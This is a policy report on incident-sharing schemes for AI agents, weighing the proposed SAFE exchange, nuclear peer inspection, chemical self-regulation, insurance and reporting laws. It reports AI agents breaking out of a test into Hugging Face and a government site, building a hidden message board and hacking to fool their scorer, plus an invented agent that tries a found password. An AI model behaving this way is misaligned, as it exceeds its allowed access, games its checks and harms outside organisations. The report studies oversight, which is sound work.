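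Some engineers might also not realise they had anything to report. OpenAI's staff who let the ExploitGym run continue in June 2026 had no obvious reason to think they had made a mistake until the agents broke into Hugging Face two weeks later. Pilots can recognise their mistakes more easily, because they usually know which altitude they were supposed to be at.

A trusted host would be easier to arrange. Trout and colleagues suggest a voluntary, anonymous database at NIST, the US standards agency. NIST doesn't punish companies, but it would still have to earn their trust. NASA earned trust with help from an industry advisory committee, which was involved in designing the system from the start. As with an AI ISAC, removing names would protect the leading developers less because there are so few of them.

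Airlines learn a lot from each other because they fly similar planes into the same airports, using the same charts. Companies that run agents have a similar overlap, since most of them rely on models from three developers. A trick that fools one shop's refund agent may well fool another's. But companies give their agents different instructions and tools, and developers replace their models every few months. A fix that took ten years, as Denver's did, would arrive long after the agents it was meant for were no longer in use.

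Competition is the biggest difference, at least for developers. US airlines compete mainly on fares, routes and service, and the accidents of the 1990s damaged confidence in flying as a whole, so in the formula *s* is high and *g* is low. AI developers have a higher *g* because they do compete on safety. Anthropic, for example, published Petri results that ranked its own model first.

Online shops are more like airlines in this respect. Few customers choose a shop based on how well it controls its refund agent, so a shop loses little by telling other shops about a fraud. An exchange could therefore start with deployers and bring in developers as suppliers, much as ASIAS has four aircraft and equipment manufacturers among its members.

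## The proposed SAFE exchange for AI agent incidents

The Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) is a plan for companies to report their AI agents' failures in confidence. Analysts would look for failures shared by several companies, and SAFE would publish ways to prevent them. In early December 2026 it was still a draft and had handled no incidents.

The Open Secure AI Alliance, which NVIDIA organised in July 2026, published the draft on 4 August, eight days after the alliance launched. NVIDIA, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face and Red Hat led the drafting, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). Hugging Face had reason to be interested, because OpenAI's agents had broken into its systems three weeks earlier. JFrog, whose software the same agents had exploited, also belongs to the alliance.

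The Open Secure AI Alliance takes comments on GitHub, a website where programmers share and discuss code. In early September, the alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* still described SAFE as a request for comments, and no final version had appeared three months later.

### What members would have to report

Joining SAFE would be voluntary, but members would agree to report certain events. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) lists three:

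- An AI system gets into another organisation's systems, or exploits them, without permission.
- An AI system breaches confidential information.
- An AI system keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that it has no permission.

Members would also report some near misses. Under the draft, "intent does not determine whether an event is reportable," so a company would have to report a break-in even if it had believed the target was simulated. The Frontier Model Forum's categories don't clearly cover such a case.

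The break-in at Australia's Medicare website would clearly count. The message board that OpenAI's agents built was inside OpenAI's own systems, so it might count only as a near miss, although it was the most useful early warning of the Hugging Face breach. SiliconANGLE includes agent misbehaviour among the things companies could share, so SAFE might well accept a report about a refund agent that pays the same customer twice. But that agent hasn't broken into anything, so a member could probably choose not to report it without breaking the rules.

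After a reportable event, members would keep nine categories of evidence, including prompts, tool calls, permissions and human approvals. TinyFish's *what the evidence list actually defines* (2026) argues that this list determines which incidents exist, because the institutions involved cannot see an event that lacks the listed evidence. That seems too harsh, since a firm that had never logged approvals would at least learn from the list what to record, and missing logs would hamper any investigator.

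### One near miss, from discovery to day 90

Suppose a company runs refund agents for online shops. Its staff discover that an agent looking for a lost parcel found a courier's password in an old email and tried to log in to the courier's system. The login failed because the password had expired. But the agent had also copied 400 customers' addresses into a folder that outsiders could open, and nobody knows yet whether anyone did.

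The table applies the deadlines reported by Axios, Cybersecurity Dive and TinyFish's *flight recorders without immunity*. Its assumptions are that the deadlines run from when the staff notice the problem, and that the attempted login is one of the near misses members must report.

| Deadline | Day in this example | What the company does |
|---|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Thursday | Tells the courier about the attempted login |
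| 72 hours, for a credible exposure of data | Sunday | Tells the shop that outsiders may have seen its customers' addresses |
| Four business days | The next Wednesday | Sends SAFE a confidential first report |
| 30 days, when appropriate | About a month later | Publishes a preliminary account of the facts |
| 90 days | About three months later | Reports what it has repaired |

The company has to warn the shop on Sunday, even if its staff are still checking who opened the folder. If they find on Monday that nobody did, they will have alarmed the shop needlessly, but the faster warning is worth that. Under SAFE's timetable, OpenAI would have told the Australian government about the Medicare break-in at once, instead of four weeks later, and filled in the details afterwards. Its preliminary public report would have been due in mid-September, about a week before Australia's prime minister announced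 the breach.

The draft, as quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, makes the 30-day report "subject to security, legal and investigative constraints". If members decide for themselves when those constraints apply, a company could delay an embarrassing report for a long time.

### What SAFE would publish

SAFE's analysts would review the whole system around an agent, including its model, tools, monitoring, staff and suppliers. The Linux Foundation says SAFE could then publish reusable tests, rules that software can read, detection rules, recommended configurations and advice on responding to incidents.

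For example, if several companies reported that their agents had logged in with passwords the agents came across, SAFE could publish a test that leaves a password in an invented email and records whether the agent tries it. It could add a detection rule that raises an alarm when an agent logs in with a password nobody gave it. It might also recommend a configuration that lets refund agents log in only to approved websites. Any company could use these without seeing the original logs or learning whose agent had failed.

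Uber has turned its own records into test tasks, and Microsoft is releasing tools that help testers turn incident findings into repeatable checks, according to SecurityWeek's *Cybersecurity Alliance Drafts SAFE Guidelines for Sharing AI Incident Data*. SAFE would turn failures from many companies into similar tests.

The exchange would need skilled staff. A pilot's report to NASA is a short account of one event, but a serious agent incident can leave thousands of records, as Hugging Face's did. Even with AI doing much of the reading, an agent incident would probably cost far more to analyse than a pilot's report.

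Publishing a test could also help attackers. Someone who read the password test might start planting passwords in emails to lure agents into places they shouldn't go. SAFE could reduce this risk by giving members time to install a safeguard before it publishes the test, which would make the know-how a club good until then. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, whose models most agents run on, aren't members of the alliance. SAFE would have to warn them too, or most agents would still be vulnerable when the test was published.

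### Flight recorders and near misses

The drafters modeled SAFE on NASA's aviation reporting system. Justin Boitano, a vice president at NVIDIA, told Axios that an agent's harness, the software that connects the model to its tools, is like a flight recorder because it can record everything the agent does. Examining these recordings after an accident would help security experts decide which safeguards the industry needs.

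The analogy combines two parts of aviation safety. Accident investigators use flight recorders, whereas NASA's system collects reports of near misses. SAFE would handle break-ins and near misses together. This could make it harder to keep blame out of the reports, because a company that has suffered a break-in may want compensation as well as an explanation.

Pilots report to NASA themselves, but under SAFE the company would report, so its lawyers could review the report first. The company would also get nothing like the receipt that pilots get for reporting.

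TinyFish points out that reports to SAFE would go to the alliance itself, not to an independent body like NASA. Removing names is only a principle in SAFE's draft, and the nine categories of evidence would make it hard to do. A prompt can identify a company by describing its products, and a competitor might guess whose agent it was from a list of its tools.

### Reporting without immunity

SAFE has no formal safe harbour. According to Axios, the alliance is relying on security teams' existing habit of sharing information about threats. Julien Soriano, NVIDIA's deputy chief information security officer, said there had been "very little pushback" and that people wanted to share.

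This is weak evidence that companies will report incidents. Soriano works for one of the drafters and spoke about a week after the draft came out, before any company had to report anything. Security teams are used to sharing information about attackers, but SAFE would ask them to describe their own company's mistakes.

TinyFish warns that a plaintiff's lawyer could demand the same evidence a member preserved for SAFE. Under the draft, "regulators and affected parties retain their legal rights". In the invented case, the shop could ask a court for the agent's logs to show that the company had left its customers' addresses in an open folder.

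The objection matters less after a serious break-in, because a US company that expects a lawsuit must already preserve relevant evidence, whether or not it belongs to an exchange. SAFE would add more legal risk for near misses, where a company might otherwise have deleted the logs after a few weeks and never written a report. But Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs expects the most useful lessons to come from near misses.

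An industry group can't grant immunity from the law. Its members could promise not to sue each other over anything they learn through SAFE, but the promise wouldn't bind their customers or a regulator. The US information-sharing law of 2015 might protect some reports of break-ins if Congress renews it. GovAI recommends that governments test safe harbours to encourage early and candid reporting, and SAFE could be a good place to try one. A safe harbour could stop a regulator from using a report as evidence while leaving victims free to claim compensation.

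### Who should hold the reports

Several of the drafters could profit from reading the incident reports. Cisco and CrowdStrike sell security products, and CrowdStrike is developing ways to use open models to detect attacks by AI and agents. Confidential reports of real failures would be very useful for that. If CrowdStrike's staff helped analyse them, the company could improve its products before competitors saw any published rule. NVIDIA's interest is less direct, since it benefits when companies run open models on their own chips.

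Security companies also know a lot about detecting attacks, so excluding them would make the analysis worse. The Linux Foundation says the draft recommends that no single vendor or part of the industry control SAFE's findings. That would prevent one company from dictating the conclusions, but it wouldn't stop an analyst from taking useful information back to their employer. A rule like the Frontier Model Forum's, limiting what recipients may do with information, would address this more directly, though it would be hard to enforce.

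*NVIDIA's Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) raised the concern that a single company largely directed the alliance. The move, which the Linux Foundation (2026) formally announced on 14 September, partly addresses that concern. But the alliance also campaigns for open models and wants policymakers to treat them as "defensive assets, not liabilities". A report about a closed model going wrong would help that campaign and one about an open model would hurt it, whereas NASA has no comparable stake in which airline's pilots make mistakes.

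One solution is for an outside organisation to hold the raw reports, as MITRE does with the airlines' pooled data. The alliance's members could agree on the questions to study and receive only the answers. A government body could also hold the reports. *Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024) proposed that Congress create a voluntary national hub for reports about AI failures. A law that created the hub could also protect the companies that used it, which a private alliance can't do.

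SAFE's draft would admit government agencies only as "non-controlling observers", but companies might still hesitate to report their own incidents if those agencies could see which company had sent a report.

### The missing developers

In late October, NVIDIA listed about 120 members of the alliance, including Microsoft, Amazon, Salesforce and Visa, but not OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta. Members support open security tools, but joining doesn't commit them to report their incidents, so we can't infer from the list how many would use SAFE.

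Cawley's *Nvidia launches Open Secure AI Alliance* (2026) ran under a headline saying there was "no room" for the first three. But the alliance says it's open to industry, so they may have chosen not to join. Disagreement over open models could explain the absence of Anthropic, which didn't sign an industry letter supporting them the weekend before the alliance launched. It explains the others' absence less well, because Google and OpenAI did sign the letter, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026).

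The absent developers do cooperate on security elsewhere. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and others launch AI cybersecurity consortium* (2024) reported that all three helped found the Coalition for Secure AI that year. They also belong to the Frontier Model Forum, and OpenAI has written its own rules for disclosing misalignment. The three developers may see little reason to join another group, especially one whose leading member sells them chips and promotes their open-model competitors.

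SAFE could still learn about a developer's models from the companies that deploy them, without the developer's help. Members such as Replit and Salesforce sell agents, and a company whose agent runs on Claude or GPT could report its failures. The deployer would have the prompts, the tool calls and the outcome, which may be enough to write a good detection rule. But the deployer couldn't explain how training had made the model behave that way, and it wouldn't know about failures in the developer's own tests, where most of the summer's break-ins began.

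### What would stop a member from staying silent

A company that can use SAFE's published tests without reporting incidents has little selfish reason to contribute, so *r* is close to zero in the formula for sharing with a competitor. SAFE could raise *r* by giving members who report regularly earlier access to the findings, or help with investigating their own incidents. It could also expel members who hide an incident, but the Linux Foundation describes SAFE as focused on learning rather than blame or enforcement.

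Outsiders can sometimes reveal an incident that a member has not reported. Under SAFE, Hugging Face could have reported its breach even if OpenAI had said nothing. Evaluators can reveal incidents too. In the week the draft came out, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that OpenAI and Anthropic models had engaged in "sustained, potentially harmful activity" against real people and organisations, according to Infosecurity Magazine. A member has a good reason to report an incident first if it knows that a victim or an evaluator may come forward.

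Near misses rarely have such a witness. If the refund company kept quiet about its agent, the courier would see only one failed login with an expired password and would have little reason to suspect an AI agent.

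## Peer inspection in nuclear power and self-regulation in chemicals

On 24 September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, a nuclear power plant near Toledo, Ohio, and the reactor began losing cooling water. Because of a misleading gauge reading, the operators thought there was plenty of water and turned off the emergency pumps. About 20 minutes later they realised what had happened and closed a backup valve. The reactor was running at low power, and its fuel survived.

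On 28 March 1979, the same kind of valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Its operators made the same mistake but took more than two hours to close the backup valve, and about half of the reactor's core melted.

Both reactors came from Babcock & Wilcox, whose staff already knew about the danger. Thirteen months before the accident, a senior engineer there had warned that operators needed clearer instructions, but the warning got lost inside the company. Relief valves had stuck open nine times at plants with its reactors, and the company hadn't told its customers. An AI developer could be in the same position if its model failed in the same way for several deployers, because probably only the developer would notice the pattern.

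A letter to Three Mile Island might not have been enough, though. Analysts without nuclear training screened the reports from other plants, and the reports could then take months to reach the person responsible for training. The training department held one two-hour class a year on other plants' experience.

### Why the utilities founded INPO

The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island concluded that obeying government rules didn't guarantee safety. It wanted the industry to set and enforce its own standards as well, and to collect and analyse operating experience from every plant. When the commission reported in October 1979, the utilities had already created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which could do both.

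They did this out of self-interest. The public judged nuclear power as a whole, so another accident anywhere could have closed plants everywhere. Joseph Rees named his 1994 book about INPO *Hostages of Each Other* after this idea, and one executive told Claims Journal (2010) that "we sink or swim together". In the formula for sharing with a competitor, *s* was very high and *g*, the gain from a rival's accident, was close to zero. Most utilities were local monopolies, so a frightened customer in Pennsylvania couldn't switch to an electricity company in Ohio.

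The utilities also learned from the accident how much of the cost of a wrecked reactor they would have to bear themselves. According to Trout and colleagues, this led the utilities to back INPO with a mutual insurer, owned by its customers and now called Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL). It covers damage to members' own plants, decontamination and the cost of interrupted electricity supply, according to INPO's *our Partners*.

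### From a stuck valve to an insurance bill

Suppose a valve sticks open at an American plant today. INPO's system would work roughly like this:

1. The plant reports the event to INPO, whose staff judge whether it could happen elsewhere. If so, they warn every plant and, when the danger is serious, recommend what to do about it.
2. About every two years, inspectors spend a couple of weeks at each plant. Some work for INPO and others are engineers on loan from other utilities. They watch the operators at work and check what the plant has done about earlier warnings.
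3. If the inspectors find a serious weakness, they write it up for the plant to fix. Between visits, INPO monitors the plant's data, which managers can compare with the rest of the industry's (American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026)).
4. INPO gives the plant a confidential rating from 1 (the best) to 5. At a private meeting, chief executives hear how each other's plants scored, and those with poor results have to explain themselves.
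5. NEIL charges lower premiums to plants with good ratings.

INPO checks whether plants act on its warnings, which NASA does not do with its aviation alerts. The chief executives' meeting also makes inaction embarrassing. Jim von Suskil of NRG Energy told Claims Journal that executives of struggling plants "are really challenged by their peers".

The mutual insurer makes part of *s* a direct financial cost. Suppose a utility pays 5% of the mutual's claims, and an accident at another company's plant costs the mutual $1bn. The utility's share is $50m. If lending a few engineers for an inspection cuts the chance of that accident from 2% to 1%, the utility saves $0.5m on average, before counting any harm to the industry's reputation. US law similarly requires the owners of all the country's large power reactors to help pay if an accident does more harm to the public than the plant's own insurance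 covers.

This is a cruder version of the charge Gordon and colleagues proposed to stop free-riding, but it requires far less information about each member.

### How well INPO has worked

No American power reactor has melted down since 1979. In the 1970s, insurers estimated that a reactor had about a one in 400 chance of a serious incident in each year it ran. Trout and colleagues cite a later study that found this estimate to be the right order of magnitude. American reactors have since run for well over 4,000 years combined, so at the old rate there would have been ten or more serious incidents. The insurers may have counted incidents that fell short of a meltdown, but the improvement is still large.

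It's harder to say how much of the improvement was due to INPO. After Three Mile Island, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, also tightened its rules, and utilities improved their control rooms and trained operators on realistic simulators. INPO's leaders told the commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill that self-regulation had transformed nuclear safety (World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* (2010)), but they were describing their own organisation's work.

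Davis-Besse had another narrow escape in 2002, when workers discovered that acid had eaten a hole almost through the reactor's steel lid. The plant may have had as little as two months of safe operation left, according to the campaign group NIRS's summary of a government audit. This time the owner had been warned about trouble at another plant, which found cracks in its reactor lid in 2001. The NRC then asked operators to inspect their lids by the end of that year, but Davis-Besse's owner persuaded it to allow a delay. Two decades of peer inspections hadn't prevented the damage either.

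INPO doesn't publish its ratings or inspection reports, so people who live near a plant can't find out whether other engineers consider it badly run. In 1984 a public interest group, the Critical Mass Energy Project, asked the NRC for copies of INPO's reports. A federal appeals court ruled in 1992 that the NRC could keep them secret. Supporters of secrecy argue that plants would be less candid if the reports became public, which is probably true. But secrecy means the public has to trust an organisation that the utilities control. In 2007, its board consisted of 12 chief executives and two presidents of member companies (NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*). The public can read INPO's own summary of the industry's safety work in the part that INPO wrote for the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*.

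*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, a 2000 study by King and Lenox, reports that INPO has at least twice shown the NRC its assessment of a plant, and that in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown. Rees called the NRC the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". A chief executive who ignored INPO therefore risked a shutdown as well as embarrassment.

### Responsible Care

The American chemical industry had similar reasons to organise. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%, and most people didn't distinguish between chemical companies. In October 1989, the industry's main trade association introduced Responsible Care, a set of codes that all members had to adopt.

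The codes contained more than 100 management practices, but companies set their own targets and assessed their own progress. A company had to keep reducing its waste, for instance, but could meet this requirement by using less office paper. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members that persistently broke the rules, but had expelled none by the time of King and Lenox's study.

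King and Lenox tested whether members of Responsible Care cut their pollution faster than other chemical companies. The programme grew from 130 to 160 companies in its first six years. Their data covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. By law, plants had to report how much of each toxic chemical they released. King and Lenox added up each plant's releases of 246 of these chemicals, weighted by how dangerous they were, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each plant's total with the total expected for a plant of its size in the same branch of the industry.

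Members polluted more than this comparison predicted and improved more slowly than non-members. The industry cut its weighted emissions by nearly half. Members improved no faster after the programme began than before, while non-members sped up. The difference between the two groups was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between companies, so it's safer to conclude that Responsible Care failed to speed up improvement than that the programme slowed it down. Members may also have appeared to pollute more at the start because they reported their emissions more carefully.

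King and Lenox suggest that polluters had the most to gain from joining. Membership made a company look responsible, and outsiders couldn't easily tell which members actually were. A careless AI company might join an exchange such as SAFE for the same reason.

Responsible Care did better on accidents than on pollution. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) studied 2,963 plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69.3%. A second method gave an estimate of only 0.66, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Over the same years, members' plants released 15.9% more weighted pollution than comparable non-members' plants.

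An explosion injures a company's own workers and wrecks its equipment, while most of the harm from routine pollution falls on other people. Companies may have used what they learned from each other about accidents, but ignored much of the advice on pollution, because only the advice on accidents saved them money. If so, a voluntary club of companies that run agents would do more to stop agents from giving wrong refunds than from breaking into other people's computers.

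From 2005, members had to pay outside auditors to certify them. This seemed to address the main criticism, but two studies covering 1996 to 2010 found no clear benefit. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found no discernible effect on emissions at 821 plants. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on the number or severity of accidents at 1,136 plants.

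Auditors may have made little difference because they checked for plans rather than results. If a code requires a company to have a plan for reducing waste, an auditor can confirm that the plan exists even if the company hasn't reduced its waste. Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, in which King reviews research on such programmes, lists impartial checks and outside pressure, such as a threat of government regulation, among the things that effective programmes share. Responsible Care gained auditors but had no equivalent of the NRC to apply that pressure.

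### How AI companies compare

The table compares the conditions that may explain why INPO achieved more than Responsible Care. The entries for AI are rough judgements.

| Condition | Nuclear power | Chemicals | AI developers | AI deployers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of companies | 26 utilities in about 2011 | About 1,500 | Six in the Frontier Model Forum | Many thousands |
| Competition | Mostly local monopolies at first | Strong | Strong, partly over safety | Often strong, but rarely over control of agents |
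| Regulator behind the club | Can close a plant | Didn't enforce the codes | No inspectorate like the NRC | Varies by industry |
| Sanctions | Peer pressure, higher premiums, referral to the NRC | Expulsion, which the association didn't use | Mostly bad publicity | Own losses, perhaps insurance terms |

AI developers are few enough for an organisation like INPO. Their chief executives could all meet together, and with only six companies, the others would notice if one was careless. Deployers are far too numerous for that, as chemical companies were.

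Local monopolies helped INPO at the start but may not be essential. Many American states opened their electricity markets to competition from the late 1990s, and INPO continued to operate. But even there, few customers chose a supplier by how safely it ran its reactors, so *g* stayed low. AI developers, by contrast, compete partly on safety.

Oil companies raised a related objection when the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill suggested that they copy INPO. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety* reports that executives worried about protecting their proprietary techniques, which vary more than those of nuclear plants. The commission responded in a chapter called *Safety is not proprietary*, where it called for the industry to reform itself alongside stricter government oversight.

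AI developers could limit inspections to matters that reveal little about how they train models. Engineers from Google could ask OpenAI how it cuts its test computers off from the internet, who receives alarms and when staff must stop a test. In June 2026, such questions might have led somebody to take the agents' message board more seriously. Inspectors would still learn something about unreleased models, so developers may prefer outside organizations that don't compete with them, such as METR and Redwood Research.

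The lack of a strong regulator would be harder to work around. The US government can intervene against a developer, and Trout and colleagues report that it held back wider use of some very capable models in 2026, partly on national security grounds. But a decision about one release can't replace permanent inspectors who could act when a club reports that a developer keeps ignoring alarms.

Outsiders also need data to tell whether self-regulation is working. King and Lenox could test Responsible Care only because plants had to report their emissions whether or not they belonged to it. Nobody could do the same study for agents, because there is no comparable record of every company's failures. A similar programme for AI companies could therefore fail just as badly without outsiders ever finding out.

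### Insurers as collectors and enforcers

Deployers can't all answer to each other at a meeting, but most of them buy insurance. Trout and colleagues proposed in July 2026 that insurers pool data on agent failures and use it to decide which safeguards their customers must have. For an online shop with a refund agent, the scheme might work like this:

1. Before selling the shop a policy, the insurer tests the agent and checks its safeguards, such as logs and spending limits. Better results earn the shop a lower premium.
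2. When the agent pays a fraudster and the shop makes a large claim, the insurer asks for a report on what went wrong in a standard format.
3. The insurer removes the names and adds the case to a database that it shares with other insurers.
4. Analysts notice that fraudsters are opening new sessions to get around refund limits at 30 shops.
5. From then on, insurers require shops to count refunds per customer if they want cover.

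The shop wants its claim paid, which gives it a reason to contribute that it lacks in most exchanges. Rival shops get the fix without speaking to each other.

American anaesthetists and their malpractice insurers did something similar from the 1980s, analysing confidential claims together and developing safer practices. Doctors who adopted these practices paid 15–25% less for insurance. Deaths fell from about one in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to one in 100,000 in the 1990s. Trout and colleagues write that many regard this work as a major cause. Drugs and monitoring equipment also improved over those years.

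Competition between insurers could undermine the plan. A strict insurer may lose customers to one that asks fewer questions, and Trout and colleagues say this is why companies with cyber insurance have been slow to adopt basic precautions. Big insurers started pooling their cyber data only in 2021. Antitrust law doesn't explain the delay, because US law lets insurers pool claims data.

Another obstacle is that insurers could face many claims at once, because a fault in one widely used model could hit thousands of customers on the same day. Trout and colleagues therefore advise insurers to exclude losses that start with a developer's model until they understand the risk better. That would protect the insurers but weaken the scheme, because an insurer that doesn't pay for developers' faults has less reason to investigate them.

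Agents can also change a lot during the term of an insurance policy. The length of the tasks they can complete alone has been doubling about every four months, according to Trout and colleagues. At that rate, an agent that can handle one-hour tasks when a shop buys a one-year policy could handle eight-hour tasks by the time it ends. Past claims would be a poor guide to the agent's risks, so Trout and colleagues want insurers to rely on repeated tests. Similarly, when nuclear insurers had few accidents to learn from, they sent their own engineers to inspect plants.

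Insurers would rarely hear about near misses, because a firm that loses nothing has no claim to file. They may also have reason to keep failures quiet, since an insurer that must pay if its customer loses a lawsuit benefits when damaging facts stay hidden. Trout and colleagues cite evidence that insurers have sometimes helped customers hide such facts. They doubt that insurers or voluntary schemes could persuade developers to share embarrassing near misses, and conclude that governments will have to make some disclosure compulsory.

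For disasters too large for ordinary insurers, they suggest that developers might set up their own mutual insurer, partly modelled on the nuclear industry's. If six developers split claims equally, a $1.2bn claim would cost each $200m, whichever company's agents had caused it. Each would have a strong financial reason to send engineers to inspect the others. But six companies are too few to spread a very large loss, and the most careful might refuse to join if that meant paying for the least careful.

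## Laws and official schemes that require AI incident reports

Trout and colleagues doubt that developers will volunteer their embarrassing near misses, but several governments now require some reports. California has done so since January 2026, New York and Illinois will follow at the start of 2027, and the EU's AI Act also requires reports. These laws could cover incidents that firms never report to private exchanges. But the state laws define an incident so narrowly that no agent breakout had clearly met their definitions by the end of November, according to Fischer and Presta.

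### What each law requires

| Law | Who reports | What counts | Deadline | Who sees the report | Do lessons reach other firms? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations | Mainly deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger | The state's Office of Emergency Services | Only through anonymised yearly summaries |
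| New York's RAISE Act (from 2027) | Large developers of the most advanced models | Essentially the same | 72 hours | A new state office, DIGIT | Perhaps, through the office's annual reports |
| Illinois's SB 315 (from 2027) | Large developers of the most advanced models | Essentially the same | 72 hours | State officials | Unclear |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models | Death and several kinds of serious harm | "Without undue delay" | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No routine duty to pass them on |

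A report under SB 53 can be very short. It gives the date, a plain description of the incident, the reason it qualifies and whether the developer was using the model internally. California's public records law doesn't apply to these reports, so competitors can't use it to get them.

From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must also send the governor and legislature a yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed. The summary must be anonymous and aggregated, and must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security. A competitor might learn from it that two models had escaped their developers' control, but probably not details such as which alarm staff had misread. The first summary will cover no incidents if none has met the law's definition.

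The EU's deadline is vaguer than the American ones. The AI Act requires developers to report "without undue delay", according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. A voluntary code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the Act, sets more specific deadlines, such as five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

Short reporting deadlines help only after a developer has discovered an incident. If a rule had given OpenAI 72 hours from discovery, its warning about the Medicare break-in would have come about three weeks earlier, but the rule would not have shortened the eight weeks before OpenAI found out.

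None of these laws would normally cover an online shop whose refund agent pays a fraudster. The state laws apply to developers, and the shop didn't train the model. The AI Act has a separate reporting duty for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, but a refund agent probably isn't high-risk. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template* gave August 2026 as the date the duty would take effect.

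Matias and Zhang criticise New York's law because the amount of computing that went into a model doesn't show how much freedom an agent has or which tools it can use, and a small model with a payment tool can lose a lot of money. They recommend criteria based on autonomy, tools and where the agent works. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office has opened a channel for companies that build products on a developer's model, and another for whistleblowers.

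### The Hugging Face breach under each definition

California officials said that the Hugging Face breach didn't meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, GovAI notes. The wording of SB 53 makes this easy to understand. The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Somebody steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and a person dies or suffers an injury.
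- A catastrophic risk causes harm. The law reserves the term for dangers on the scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1bn in damage, from a single incident.
- A developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or suffers an injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

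OpenAI clearly lost control of its agents, but nobody was hurt. Deception is the closest fit, because Wijk and colleagues found that the agents broke in mainly to learn how to fool the exam's scorer. ExploitGym was designed to provoke hacking, not deception, so the exception for tests might not apply. OpenAI would still have had to conclude that fooling a scorer showed a higher risk of catastrophe, and a developer's lawyers could easily decide that it didn't.

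The EU's definition of a serious incident is broader but still doesn't fit well. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) quotes its four parts: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental rights obligations, and serious harm to property or the environment. Fischer and Presta think this arguably leaves out the Hugging Face breach. The European Commission says serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance isn't binding. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude instead that the breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

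OpenAI did report the breach to the AI Office, so the definition mattered less than it might have. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic had both voluntarily handed over documents, and that the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Anthropic's case concerned a model that had gained access to three outside organisations. The AI Office could enforce these rules only from 2 August, and Mätzler says it sent its first requests to developers on 24 August.

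The requests cover security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the security questions included whether models run in environments they can't break out of. The answers would also interest competitors, but the AI Act requires officials to protect trade secrets and other confidential information. The AI Office could still turn the answers into general guidance.

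The inquiry may also test the Act's scope. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test, and lawyers told reporters that its research exemption covers testing. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, however. A laboratory test that accidentally reaches a real company is hard to classify, and most of the summer's break-ins were of this type.

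OpenAI handled a later incident, known as RubyGems, differently. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that a Commission spokesperson confirmed the company had filed no formal report, although the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI. The article adds that the Act isn't entirely clear about how severe an incident must be to require a report. While that remains unclear, a developer can report only widely known incidents and withhold the rest unless someone asks about them.

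### Control incidents and near misses

The US government has written a definition that fits misbehaving agents much better, but nobody has to use it. It appears in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which NIST, the NSA and CISA published on 16 October 2026. "Super intelligence" is the government's preferred term for advanced AI.

The document defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions without instruction that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures, even if nobody outside the company is affected. A control near miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but didn't become one. In July 2025 there was no generally accepted definition of an AI incident, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025),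 so an official definition that includes near misses is useful even if it isn't legally binding.

The definition excludes actions that an attacker directed, for example through prompt injection, because the agencies would treat those as instructed. The Frontier Model Forum's categories cover attacks on models well but are weak on misbehaviour that involves no attacker. A developer that used both could fit most of what it learns into one or the other.

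The table applies three definitions to real and invented events. The entries are rough judgements, except for the California officials' view of the Hugging Face breach.

| Event | SB 53 | EU AI Act | Federal practices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents break into Hugging Face | No | Disputed | Control incident |
| Agents improvise a message board inside OpenAI | Probably not | Probably not | Control incident or near miss |
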